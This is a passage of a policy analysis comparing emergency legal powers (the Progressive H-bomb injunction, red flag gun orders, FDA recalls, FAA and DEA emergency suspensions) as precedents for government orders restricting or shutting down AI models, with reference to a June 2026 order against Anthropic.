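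Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. He then ruled on written statements, without hearing the experts questioned. This was probably a mistake, because the main dispute was a technical one about how much of the article a competent reader could already find elsewhere. Neutral experts could have searched the literature for him. Anthropic and the government had much the same dispute in June 2026.

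By June the magazine had better evidence. Two secret government reports on bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for years, and the government agreed that one of them revealed all three of the concepts it was trying to protect. Warren kept the injunction anyway. He ruled that declassifying the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. At the restraining-order stage, that kind of doubt should count against the party that wants the order, but by June, with the injunction already in place, it counted against the magazine.

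### Why the outcomes differed

Warren gave three reasons for treating the hydrogen bomb case differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events that were at least three years old. The government had offered little reason to think that publishing them would threaten security rather than embarrass officials. Most important to Warren, Congress had passed a law that fitted the hydrogen bomb case. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing restricted data, including bomb designs, if there is reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and it allows injunctions. In 1971 the government had relied on the Espionage Act, which allowed criminal penalties but not injunctions, and Justice Marshall voted against the government for that reason.

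The statute may have mattered less than Warren suggested, since he also wrote that he would have granted the injunction without it. The size of the possible harm seems to have decided the case. Warren wrote that wrongly restraining the magazine would infringe the freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This is the cost-benefit formula with an H so large that almost any p is enough. But Warren had also found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. The harm the order prevented was therefore that country getting a bomb sooner, which could still be very serious but is not the same as annihilation. An official makes the same mistake by describing the worst thing anyone could do with an AI model without asking how much one jailbreak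 adds to the danger.

No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. On September 16 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together a design from public sources. The government announced the next day that it would drop the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1. As with Legion's lawsuit, the order ended without a court rejecting the legal theory behind it.

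### How many one-sided orders survive a hearing

Too few one-sided orders have been issued against AI models to know how often they would survive a hearing. Much more is known about red flag orders, formally extreme risk protection orders, which bar a dangerous person from having guns. *Patterns of court-ordered behavioral health evaluations among extreme risk protection order respondents* counts 22 states with such laws in January 2026. Usually a police officer files a petition, and a judge who has heard only the officer issues a temporary order. At a hearing some days later, the gun owner can respond and the judge decides whether to issue a final order, typically for up to a year.

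*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) draws on court files from 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. Courts held final hearings on 83.5% of the petitions, and 77.5% of those hearings ended in a final order.

| State | Temporary orders granted | Final hearings | Final orders granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 98% | 2,281 | 94% |
| Washington | Unknown | 396 | 88% |
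| Colorado | 60% | 27 | 85% |
| California | Unknown | 694 | 76% |
| Maryland | 72% | 968 | 67% |
| Connecticut | Unknown | 1,172 | 51% |

Maryland refused far more temporary orders than Florida did, and then refused more final orders too, which suggests that judges weren't simply screening out weak petitions at the start. One likely reason for the difference is that only police could file in Florida, while civilians filed over 40% of Maryland's petitions. In *Colorado's first year of extreme risk protection orders*, judges granted 85% of police petitions and 15% of those from family or household members.

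These figures don't track each temporary order to its outcome, but two smaller counts come closer. *Extreme risk protection orders in King County, Washington* reports that judges granted all 75 temporary orders petitioners sought in 2017 and 2018, and that 65 of them (87%) became one-year orders. In Colorado in 2020, judges issued 61 temporary orders and about 80% as many full orders (49).

The rest were not necessarily mistakes, because someone may have recovered from a crisis or given up their guns before the hearing. Connecticut's figure is low partly because its courts put 28% of final hearings in a separate category, used when the owner transferred the guns or agreed to have them destroyed. Without those cases, its rate rises to about 70%. A final order doesn't prove that the first judge was right either, since Barnard and colleagues count orders that the gun owner didn't contest.

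An AI company would have good lawyers and would contest almost everything, so its success rate could be quite different from the rate in red flag cases. The red flag figures are more useful as an example of record-keeping. Researchers could count these orders because the petitions leave court files, which is more than the public reports on FISA allow.

### An order against an AI provider

Rule 65 provides a procedure, but the government also needs a legal claim that it is likely to win. It would have a few possible claims, but none was written for AI.

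The Atomic Energy Act is the closest fit, but it does not cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a jailbreak led a model to explain how to build a nuclear weapon, the government could ask a judge to make the provider block those answers. In *The Progressive*'s case, the government asked only for the removal of certain technical passages. The equivalent for a model is a filter, and a complete shutdown would be hard to justify unless filtering failed.

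The government could instead go to court under export-control law. It would have to persuade a judge at the start that using a hosted model is an export, which was the weakest part of its case in June 2026. The government could also use the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the commission seek restraining orders against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This definition could cover a model that defrauds its users, but it fits awkwardly when the danger is that a user will attack someone else.

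Finally, the government could argue that it needs no statute to act against a grave enough threat. Warren accepted this as an alternative ground, but no appeals court reviewed it, and Marshall had taken the opposite view in 1971. The provider would probably reply that a model's answers are speech and that stopping them is a prior restraint.

In a frightening enough case, the government could probably still get a restraining order lasting a few days, as it did in 1971 and 1979. It would have much more trouble at the hearing that followed, particularly over a cyber threat like the one officials alleged in June. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic won interim relief after the government had time to present its evidence.

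The government would rarely have a good reason to keep its request for a restraining order secret from the provider of a hosted model, because the provider can do little to defeat the order and may be able to fix the problem the same day. The case for acting without notice is strongest when a developer is about to release open weights, because it could publish them before the judge rules.

Even then, the order has to come before the release. It binds the parties, their staff and agents, and anyone actively working with them who knows about it, but not strangers who have already downloaded the weights. Similarly, the order against *The Progressive* did not stop a newspaper across town from printing Hansen's letter.

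## Food, drug and device recalls by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order some dangerous products off the market on its own authority and hear objections afterwards, whereas a government that wants a restraining order has to persuade a judge first. The FDA has no general power to recall medicines, however, and as of April 2026 it had ordered a food recall only once.

### What the FDA can order

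The products that the FDA says it can order a company to recall include food, medical devices, certain biologics (a group that includes vaccines and blood products), tobacco and cosmetics. Congress granted these powers piecemeal. Before 2011, the agency generally had to persuade a food company to recall a product or get a court order, although infant formula had its own recall law from 1980. The cosmetics power is so new that the agency finished its guidance on it only in October 2026 (Ritter, 2026, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls*).

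Medicines are the biggest gap in the FDA's power to order recalls. The agency can order controlled substances, such as opioids, off the market, but with most other drugs it can only ask the manufacturer for a recall, go to court, or act against the drug's approval. Congress Docket's *Recall Unsafe Drugs Act of 2023* (2023) summarises a House bill that would have given the FDA a broader power to order drug recalls. The bill went to a committee the day after its introduction and got no further.

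The table compares the main powers. The cosmetics row draws on the text published by FindLaw, and the controlled substances row draws on the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*.

| Product | Step before the first order | Hearing after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Food, except infant formula | A chance to stop sales and recall voluntarily | Within 2 days |
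| Cosmetics | A chance to stop sales and recall voluntarily | Within 10 days |
| Controlled substances | A chance to consult the agency | Within 10 days |
| Medical devices | A chance to consult the agency, under FDA regulations | Within 10 days |
| Tobacco | None in the statute | Within 10 days |
| Other approved drugs (suspension of approval only) | None in the statute | Expedited, with no fixed deadline |

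Except in the last row, the first order only requires the company to stop distributing the product. After the company has had a chance to be heard, the FDA can order it to recall what it has already sold.

### From warning to recall in three days

The FDA's only food recall order followed its investigation in early 2018 of salmonella infections linked to kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or opioid withdrawal. Six samples of kratom from Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company, tested positive for salmonella. According to the FDA, the company denied investigators access to its records, and its employees refused to discuss the findings.

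Under section 350l of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA must first find a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated (contaminated, for example) or has an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. The strains in Triangle's products did not match the outbreak, so the finding depended on the contamination, not on any known illness.

The law then requires the agency to give the company a chance to act voluntarily. On Friday, March 30, the FDA sent Triangle a formal notice warning that it could order the company to stop distribution within 24 hours. Triangle did not comply, and the FDA issued that order on Saturday. The company had a right to an informal hearing within two days but gave it up by not responding in time. The FDA ordered the recall on Monday, April 2, according to Daily Intake's *FDA issues first ever mandatory recall order for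 kratom products* (2018).

After any hearing, the FDA must withdraw or change the order if the grounds for it are inadequate. If a recall is necessary, the agency sets a timetable and requires progress reports. It must also issue a press release that names the food and describes the risk.

Only the FDA Commissioner can order a recall or cancel one. This makes it hard for junior officials to turn the power into a routine, as FBI agents did with exigent letters. But the law sets no expiry date for an order, and a late hearing does not cancel it. The agency therefore loses nothing by delaying, whereas under FISA delay ends the surveillance.

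A food safety bill that passed the House in 2009 would normally have required the hearing to come before the order to stop distribution. The Congressional Research Service's *The FDA’s Authority to Recall Products* (2010) explains that the FDA could have skipped that hearing only with credible evidence of an imminent threat. The final law has no separate test of imminence. Instead, it requires the FDA to give the company a chance to act first, though the agency can make that period as short as it chooses.

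### Faulty devices and a diabetes drug

The FDA's power to recall medical devices, in section 360h(e) of Title 21, has a similar trigger, a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The FDA first issues an order to stop distribution and have doctors and hospitals stop using the device. After an opportunity for a hearing, it can expand the order into a recall or cancel it. The FDA cannot recall a device from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it in use.

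The FDA has used this power four times since 1990, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and has not used it since 1992. These figures come from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, which also counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 3,788 of those recalls, the FDA found it in 145, and the FDA formally requested the remaining one.

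Section 355(e) allows the health secretary to suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must make this decision personally, and the company then gets an expedited hearing. The power appears to have been used only once, in July 1977, when Secretary Joseph Califano suspended approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. Califano gave patients ninety days to move to other treatments.

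Doctors who treated diabetics sued to block the suspension, but a federal district court in Washington refused in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). The court accepted that a hazard can be imminent without being a sudden crisis if serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure for withdrawing a drug could finish. Califano had also considered the risk to patients who would lose the drug, whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal, and whether a milder measure would work.

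Those questions are sensible to ask about an AI model too, but the court's definition of "imminent" would be a poor one to copy, because more dangers count as emergencies when the ordinary procedure is slower. The United States has no ordinary procedure for withdrawing an AI model, so almost any serious danger would qualify. A trigger for emergency action against AI should probably name a period, such as the days or weeks that a prompt hearing would take.

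### Restraint, threat or reluctance

The FDA has issued only one mandatory food recall order in fifteen years. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026) found no other as of April 2026, and the FDA's own reports, such as the *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024*, record no activity under the food power in most years since. There is therefore no sign that use of the power is expanding, but the low number could mean that companies fear the power or that the agency is afraid to use it.

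The threat does seem to work when the FDA makes it formally. Before Triangle, the agency had begun the process against two companies. Kasel, which sold pet treats contaminated with salmonella, gave in and recalled everything it had made in the period the FDA identified, according to Food Safety Magazine. USPlabs, which sold a dietary supplement with an inadequately tested ingredient, recalled it three days after receiving the formal letter. The FDA sent the device manufacturer a warning letter in November 2022 and a formal recall request in August 2023, and the manufacturer likewise began the recall that month.

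In each of these cases, the slow part came before the formal process began. The FDA learned of Kasel's contaminated treats in September 2012 and began the formal process in February 2013. With USPlabs, getting to that point took about two months, from September to November 2013.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Food-Recall Process* (2017) examined 30 voluntary recalls chosen from the 1,557 reported between October 2012 and May 2015. The median time from the FDA learning of a possible hazard to the start of the recall was 29 days, and the mean was 57. Two companies acted before the FDA knew of the problem. The slowest company took 303 days and gave away samples of its supplement for more than eight months after a warning letter.

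The staff picked these 30 recalls partly because of how long they had taken, and the FDA considered all of them among its most complex. In a statement quoted by Just Food, the agency said that recalls in the period began in less than a week on average, though it called the slow ones "unacceptable". The staff and the FDA are probably both right. Most companies have their own reasons to recall dangerous food quickly, so an ordered recall matters mainly for the few that don't. The sample is therefore a poor guide to food recalls in general, but a fairly good one to cases in which the government might need to force a recall.

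One cause of delay was the health hazard evaluation, a safeguard the FDA had to complete before starting the formal process. In this evaluation, a committee of FDA scientists judges how dangerous the product is. If the hazard resembled an earlier one, the committee could reuse the earlier evaluation. Fourteen of the 30 recalls needed a new evaluation, and in 12 of those the company had started its recall before the committee finished. In those 12, the committee finished a median of 111 days after the FDA learned of the possible hazard.

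Staff also disagreed about what "reasonable probability" meant. Some thought they needed "water tight" evidence, while others would have accepted less. The agency's interim procedures had not settled the question in more than four years. Officials said they had to gather stronger evidence when a company resisted. That is understandable, since the company might sue, but it gives the least cooperative companies the most time. In one case, nut butter contaminated with salmonella made at least 14 people ill, and 161 days passed before the company agreed to a recall.

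After an early warning from the inspector general in 2016, the FDA created a team to speed up difficult cases. Its process against Triangle two years later took three days, which suggests that the agency had become faster. But the case was an easy one, because Triangle had six positive samples and would not talk to investigators.

A harder case came in March 2026, when the FDA linked raw cheddar from Raw Farm, a California company, to an outbreak of *E. coli* and recommended a recall. By March 15 the company had declined, and by March 30 it had not responded to a second request. It recalled the cheese "under protest" on April 2. Nine people fell ill, more than half of them children under five, but the last known illness began in February, before the FDA's first public notice.

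The FDA never ordered a recall and did not explain why, although members of Congress had urged it to order one in a letter published by Rosa DeLauro's office. At a hearing in April, Representative Greg Landsman asked whether Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s relationship with the company's chief executive had affected its treatment. *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends* (Henderson, 2026) quotes the head of an association of food and drug officials, who called the decision "unusual". He also told the hearing that it is about as rare for a company to refuse a recall during a critical health threat as it is for the FDA to order one.

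There is no public evidence that the FDA favoured the company, and the agency may have doubted its own evidence. But if it did favour the company, after-the-fact review would not have revealed this, because a hearing follows an order and the FDA issued none. The same spring, the agency responded to another refusal with a public warning. Food Safety News' *FDA issues warning after cookie company refuses to recall products* (2026) reported that Imperial Nougat would not recall sweets containing undeclared milk, wheat and tree nuts, which can kill people with allergies.

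The FDA therefore rarely uses its recall power both because companies take the threat seriously and because the agency is reluctant to make it. Congress tried to distinguish these reasons by requiring a yearly count of the companies that received a formal chance to recall and of those that refused. But the count leaves out informal requests, so a company can refuse one, as Raw Farm did, without appearing in the figures. The FDA also reads the law as covering only public warnings that it issues after a formal letter.

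### The same steps for a hosted model

The FDA's powers suggest a sequence for acting against a hosted AI model. The government would first ask for a fix, then restrict the model, then suspend it, and withdraw it only after a hearing.

A medical device recall can consist of a fix. GAO gives the example of an insulin pump, whose manufacturer may only need to correct the software that calculates the dose. For an AI model, the provider could train a new filter or block a type of request. The food law also lets the FDA limit an order to certain areas or markets if that would not endanger public health. A government could similarly limit a model to approved customers, as it did with Mythos 5 two weeks after Anthropic had switched it off. Under the FDA's sequence, this restriction would have come before the shutdown.

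A shutdown can be harder to justify when a milder step is available. In the invented example, a shutdown prevents $60 million of harm a day if the threat is real, and costs $10 million a day whether or not it is. Suppose a filter would prevent $54 million of that harm and cost $2 million. Choosing a shutdown instead would prevent only $6 million more harm and cost $8 million more, so it would be a mistake even if the threat were certainly real. If the filter prevented only half the harm, a shutdown would prevent $30 million more for the same extra $8 million. It would then be justified if the chance of a real threat exceeded 8/30, or about 27%, compared with 17% when the only alternative is to do nothing.

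A formal first letter would also have left no doubt about whether the government asked Anthropic for a fix before the June order. Under the food law, the government would have had to make its finding and give Anthropic a chance to act before ordering anything. Twenty-four hours would have been too short to train the classifier that Anthropic eventually built, but it might have been enough to set up a cruder temporary filter that also blocked many harmless coding requests.

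Officials need to check that companies keep their voluntary promises. The owner of Oasis Brands, a cheese company, agreed with the FDA to halt distribution, then packed and shipped cheese that he knew had tested positive for listeria. He later went to prison. Officials can check a repair to a hosted model by trying the jailbreak again, and suspending the model cuts off every user at once. Stopping the sale of recalled food is much harder. The FDA has complained of shops that kept stocking recalled products after being told of the recall, and the inspector general found a mislabelled supplement still on sale in three stores about 300 days after the company announced its recall.

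A company that acts voluntarily under threat of an order is also at a disadvantage, because no hearing takes place and nobody tests the government's evidence. Raw Farm recalled about $1.5 million of cheese while still denying that it had caused the outbreak. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 similarly went ahead without a hearing to test the government's evidence. A law could let a company comply first and still ask for a review.

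Any such law should also set a deadline for ending the restriction. The FDA aims to close a device recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing it, but it missed this target in 74% of the cases GAO examined. For the most dangerous devices, it took 263 working days on average, or about a year. Manufacturers' groups told GAO that patients may avoid a useful device in the meantime because they think it is still faulty. An AI company that had repaired its model would lose customers during a similar delay.

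### Testing food and testing a model

The comparison between food and AI models is weakest when it comes to evidence of danger. A laboratory can grow salmonella from a sample, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. There is no equally settled test for whether a model gives people a dangerous ability. That depends on who is using the model, how hard they try to get past its safeguards, and what they could do without it. Unlike salmonella in kratom, a dangerous ability can also have benefits. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

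The evidence in food cases can be uncertain. In the Raw Farm case, all seven patients who could name a brand of raw dairy had consumed the company's products. But FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026) reports that only one of 19 cheese samples tested positive, and that sample matched a different outbreak. None of the patients in that other outbreak reported eating or drinking the company's products. The company said its own tests had produced 14,000 negative results. The food law lets the FDA order a recall without a positive test, but requires it to report to Congress whenever it does. A similar rule would suit orders against AI models that officials issue before anyone has tested the danger.

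The health hazard evaluation is worth copying, because specialists have to write down how serious the danger is before a political official acts. In June, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have been the natural choice to write it. But the evaluation needs a deadline, because the FDA's committee was slow with unfamiliar hazards, and almost every hazard from a new AI model would be unfamiliar.

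The tobacco law contains another useful rule. Because every cigarette is dangerous, the U.S. Code lets the FDA stop a tobacco product only for a defect "not ordinarily contained in tobacco products on the market". Under a similar trigger for AI, close to the test Maldonado proposes, a government could act only against a model more dangerous than those people can already use. But it could not use this trigger against a danger that all the leading models shared. Such a danger would require an industry-wide rule, which a legislature can make after an ordinary hearing.

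### A hearing before the agency's own staff

Under federal food and drug law, a company at an informal hearing can bring a lawyer, hear the reasons for the action, question the agency's witnesses and present its own evidence. A health department employee who took no part in the action, and does not answer directly to anyone who did, presides and then writes a report.

This separation is weakest with the Commissioner, who alone decides whether to order a food recall and whether to cancel it after the hearing. The appeal open to Anthropic in June was weaker still, because it went to one of Lutnick's subordinates. An independent board, like the one that hears pilots' appeals, would avoid this problem.

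Nobody knows how well the two-day food hearing would work, since the only company to receive a recall order never asked for a hearing. For an AI model, two days is enough to find out whether the government has written evidence, whether it asked for a fix and whether a filter would solve the problem. It may be too short for testing a jailbreak on several rival models. For controlled substances, the U.S. Code lets the FDA cancel its order after the hearing, turn it into a recall, or continue it "until a date specified in such order". An AI law could likewise keep a model suspended for a few more days while independent engineers ran the tests.

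## Emergency suspensions of pilots' and drug sellers' licences

A food company that contests a recall order has to argue before staff of the agency that issued it, but a pilot who loses a licence under an emergency order can go to a separate agency, which must answer within five days. Congress added that review in 2000, after pilots complained that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declared too many emergencies. In 2016 Congress changed the conditions under which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can use its emergency power against drug sellers, but did not change how the use of that power is reviewed.

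### How the FAA grounds a pilot

Pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair stations need FAA certificates. If the FAA tries to suspend or revoke one, the holder can ordinarily appeal and keep working until the appeal ends, which may take months or years. But if the FAA decides safety requires immediate action, it can issue an emergency order. The holder has no chance to respond beforehand, and the order stays in force during the appeal. Appeals go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA.

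GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) examined the 3,742 cases that the FAA began with an emergency order and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. Nearly 60% of the orders were against pilots, and 118 were against airlines, air taxis, airports and other operators.

The best-known case involved Bob Hoover, an aerobatics pilot. According to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, FAA inspectors watched him at an air show in Oklahoma City in 1992, and two months later reported that his flying had been badly flawed and that he seemed "frail". That December, independent doctors and a psychiatrist appointed by the FAA examined him and found him fit. The FAA grounded him the following April anyway. It later gave back his medical certificate, which pilots need to fly, then revoked it with immediate effect in December 1993, at least a year after learning of the performance.

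Senator James Inhofe took up the cause and told the Senate about other pilots, including Ted Stewart, an American Airlines captain. The FAA issued an emergency revocation against Stewart in 1996, partly over records he had allegedly falsified in 1979. At a 1998 hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives heard complaints that the FAA used emergency revocations to pressure people into surrendering their certificates.

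### Good evidence, doubtful urgency

Emergency orders rose from 322 in fiscal year 1990 to a peak of 573 in 1996, then fell to 460 in 1997. Their share of all cases in which the FAA tried to suspend or revoke a certificate rose from 10% to 21%. That rise overstates the growth in emergency orders, because the FAA had also begun to handle many minor violations with warning letters and similar steps. If it had brought as many certificate cases in 1997 as in 1990, emergency orders would have made up about 15% of them.

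Some of the growth came from a change of policy in 1990, when the FAA decided that it should normally revoke a certificate at once if the holder was unqualified. Before then, it had handled many such cases through its ordinary process. Emergency revocations rose from 184 in 1990 to between 264 and 382 a year afterwards.

The FAA reasoned that an unqualified pilot could otherwise keep flying until a long appeal ended. The court that upheld the suspension of the diabetes drug phenformin accepted a similar argument. Faster ordinary appeals would have removed much of the FAA's reason for the change.

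Of 2,311 emergency revocations by the FAA, 72% ended in revocation and 14% in a suspension, and the FAA dropped or lost only about 5% of the cases. The results for 1,431 emergency suspensions were less clear, because many ended when the holder let the certificate expire or passed a new test, and some of those who passed may have been qualified already. An earlier count, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), covered 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991, five of which were later overturned or reduced to a lesser penalty.

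The FAA's claims of urgency were much less convincing. In half of the 3,742 cases, it issued the order more than 132 days after learning of the violation. It acted within ten days in only 4% of cases and took more than a year in 14%. So the FAA had usually identified a real violation, but it had expanded its use of the emergency power mainly to less urgent cases.

A long investigation doesn't prove that there was no danger. Inspectors may not know at first that a pilot is unqualified, and the pilot may be just as dangerous when they find out. But if the daily risk is constant, a pilot who has flown for 132 days adds only about 5% to the total risk by flying for another week. In many of these cases, the FAA could have heard the pilot's side first at little extra risk.

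Use of the power also varied by region. Emergency orders made up 38% of certificate cases in the Southwest and 14% in the South. One cause was an examiner in the Southwest who had failed to test mechanics properly, so nearly 200 of them had to retake the test. GAO attributed other differences to regional enforcement practices.

### The five-day challenge

Before 2000, pilots could appeal an emergency order to the NTSB, which had 60 days to decide the case. But as the NTSB's *Practice and procedures* explains, no administrative body could review the FAA's finding that there was an emergency. Pilots' groups, airlines and business aviation groups supported the Hoover Bill, which aimed to change this. *Emergency Certificate Revocations (Hoover Bill)* (2000), a brief from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, argued that the bill would prevent abuse without reducing safety.

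Under the resulting law, *49 USC 44709*, a pilot has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review the emergency finding. The NTSB must decide within five days of the request, and the pilot stays grounded in the meantime. If the NTSB finds no emergency, the pilot can fly again while the case continues. The 60-day limit on the whole case still applies.

In the first six months, pilots and other certificate holders filed 24 of these challenges and lost all of them. Six failed on procedure, including one that was late and two that did not include a copy of the order. The NTSB's chief judge, William Fowler, rejected the other 18 after considering them.

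Fowler's rulings left pilots little to argue. Under the NTSB's first rules, Fowler had to assume that all the FAA's factual allegations were true, and could overrule the FAA only if it had abused its discretion. A pilot named Esser challenged the emergency finding against him. He had allegedly made 13 flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate expired, and the FAA revoked his licence about 17 months later, when he had a valid certificate again. Fowler upheld the finding, reasoning that "emergency" can describe a serious situation "without regard to time sensitivity".

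An airline dispatcher named Baird also brought a challenge. In March 2000 she learned that her school's records did not show enough training, and she sent the FAA certified details of her training. She heard nothing for five months, then received an emergency suspension. Fowler called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove she was qualified. When AVweb's writer asked him what case could succeed, he replied that it "would be hard to think of any".

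In its 2003 final rules for applying this part of the U.S. Code, the NTSB told its judges to stop deferring to the FAA. A judge now decides whether letting the pilot fly during the appeal would probably compromise safety. The NTSB expected the FAA to start explaining its emergency findings, since a judge might otherwise rule without knowing the FAA's reasons. But the NTSB kept the assumption that the FAA's allegations are true, and said that a slow investigation is not enough by itself to overturn an emergency finding.

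The NTSB said it kept the assumption because the 60-day appeal already tests the facts, and Congress had not meant the five-day review to replace that appeal. Pilots' groups replied that someone who did not do what the FAA alleges has no useful argument to make for two months. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), which summarises the debate, reports that a transport workers' union compared the review to a restraining order and proposed that the FAA have to show it is likely to win. The NTSB answered that a safety agency acting in the public interest raises different questions from a civil lawsuit.

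That answer is weak, because the government often seeks restraining orders in the public interest and still has to give the judge evidence. The law firm MMO Legal Services suggested a better compromise. The FAA would swear to its allegations, and the judge would presume them true unless the pilot produced evidence against them. This would take little more time than the current review, and it would have helped Baird, who already had certified training records.

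AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals* reports that the NTSB made one concession by letting judges consider a pilot's evidence about whether there is an emergency, though it said it lacked the resources to hold hearings on these requests. One pilot had already won with such evidence. The FAA accused him of refusing a random drug test by leaving before it was finished. He showed that he had passed a breath test, and that he had paid for and passed a drug test at the same facility about three hours later. The judge assumed that he had left early but found no immediate danger.

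Challenges can succeed, but probably not often. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* reports 120 emergency appeals and 29 challenges to the emergency finding in fiscal year 2024, but does not give the results of those challenges. In 68 cases, the certificate holder gave up the right to the fast procedure. A likely reason is that 60 days is a short time to prepare a defence against an agency that may have investigated for a year.

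Pilots still complain about the FAA's use of emergency orders. AOPA's December 2024 article *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB* accuses the agency of using them to avoid a rule against stale charges. That rule generally lets a judge dismiss charges if the FAA waited more than six months to notify the pilot. It does not apply if the FAA claims the pilot is unqualified, which is also the usual basis for an emergency revocation.

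### What fast review gave pilots

The 2000 reform has probably reduced safety very little, since judges leave most emergency orders in force. It gave pilots a ruling within a week from someone outside the FAA, and later a better chance of learning the FAA's reasons. But it did much less for pilots who dispute the facts. An independent ruling that upholds an order without testing the evidence can also make a weak order look stronger.

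The timetable resembles FISA's, but the FISA judge reviews only the evidence, while the NTSB judge assumes the evidence is sound and reviews whether there is an emergency. An order against an AI model could be wrong because the evidence is unsound or because there is no emergency.

With the same right as a pilot, Anthropic could have challenged the June 12 order by the evening of June 14 and had an answer by June 19. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act sets similar deadlines of 48 hours and five days. But the judge would have had to assume that the jailbreak worked as the government alleged. Anthropic's best argument would have been that other public models could find the same software flaws, so waiting a few days would add little danger. It is unclear whether the judge could have considered this argument, because the same evidence bears on both the urgency and the underlying charge.

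Fast review also does not compensate a pilot for lost work. A pilot or company that wins can recover legal fees if the FAA's case was not substantially justified. Air Trek, an air carrier, recovered fees after the NTSB found in 2009 that the evidence did not support its emergency revocation. But in 2010 a federal appeals court agreed that two people could not recover their fees, because the FAA had withdrawn its case before the hearing, so they had not technically won. The government could avoid a ruling by backing down, as with Legion's lawsuit over the June order, and in this case it also avoided paying the legal fees.

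NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, said that several companies with outstanding safety records had closed because of emergency orders in cases that should have gone through the ordinary procedure. The group represents such companies, and its statement did not name them, but the claim is plausible because 60 days without revenue could ruin a small air taxi firm even if it wins its case.

### How the DEA suspends a drug seller

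Anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses controlled drugs, including opioids, needs a DEA registration. There are about 1.7 million registrants. The DEA has two main ways to take a registration away:

- An order to show cause tells registrants to explain why they should keep their registration. They can continue selling or prescribing until the DEA makes a final decision.
- An immediate suspension order, under section 824(d) of Title 21, stops them at once. The trigger is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety".

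In both procedures, a registrant who asks for a hearing goes before a DEA judge, who makes a recommendation to the head of the DEA. There is no outside board like the NTSB. A suspended registrant can ask a federal court to block the order, which otherwise stays in force until the case ends.

The law did not define imminent danger until April 2016. Drug distributors had sought the definition for several years, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Prescription drug abuse legislation signed law*. Under U.S. Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 145*, the danger must come from the registrant's failure to meet its legal obligations. There must also be a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without an immediate suspension.

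This made emergency suspensions harder to justify, because the DEA has to show that harm is both likely and close, and that only an immediate suspension would prevent it. That is harder to show for a distributor than for a doctor, because a distributor's pills pass through a pharmacy before anyone takes them. But the harm need not be very grave, since the definition includes drug abuse. The DEA could probably meet the test easily for a clinic that was still selling pills to addicts.

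### Did the law cause the fall in suspensions?

Congress passed the law by unanimous consent and with little publicity. An argument followed more than a year later, after reports suggested that the law had stripped the DEA of its powers (National Law Review). The figures below come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Fiscal years end on September 30, so the law took effect in the middle of fiscal year 2016.

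| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The law cannot have caused most of the fall in suspensions, because they dropped from 59 to 5 before Congress passed it, but it may have kept them from rising again. In the law's first full year, the DEA issued four fewer suspensions than the year before and 23 more orders to show cause, which is consistent with officials turning to the slower procedure. But the numbers are small, and the inspector general said it was too early to judge the law's effect.

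Part of the fall in suspensions followed the end of two large operations against clinics in Florida. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, and for one in the next five years. But suspensions in the rest of the country also fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 26 a year to 8.

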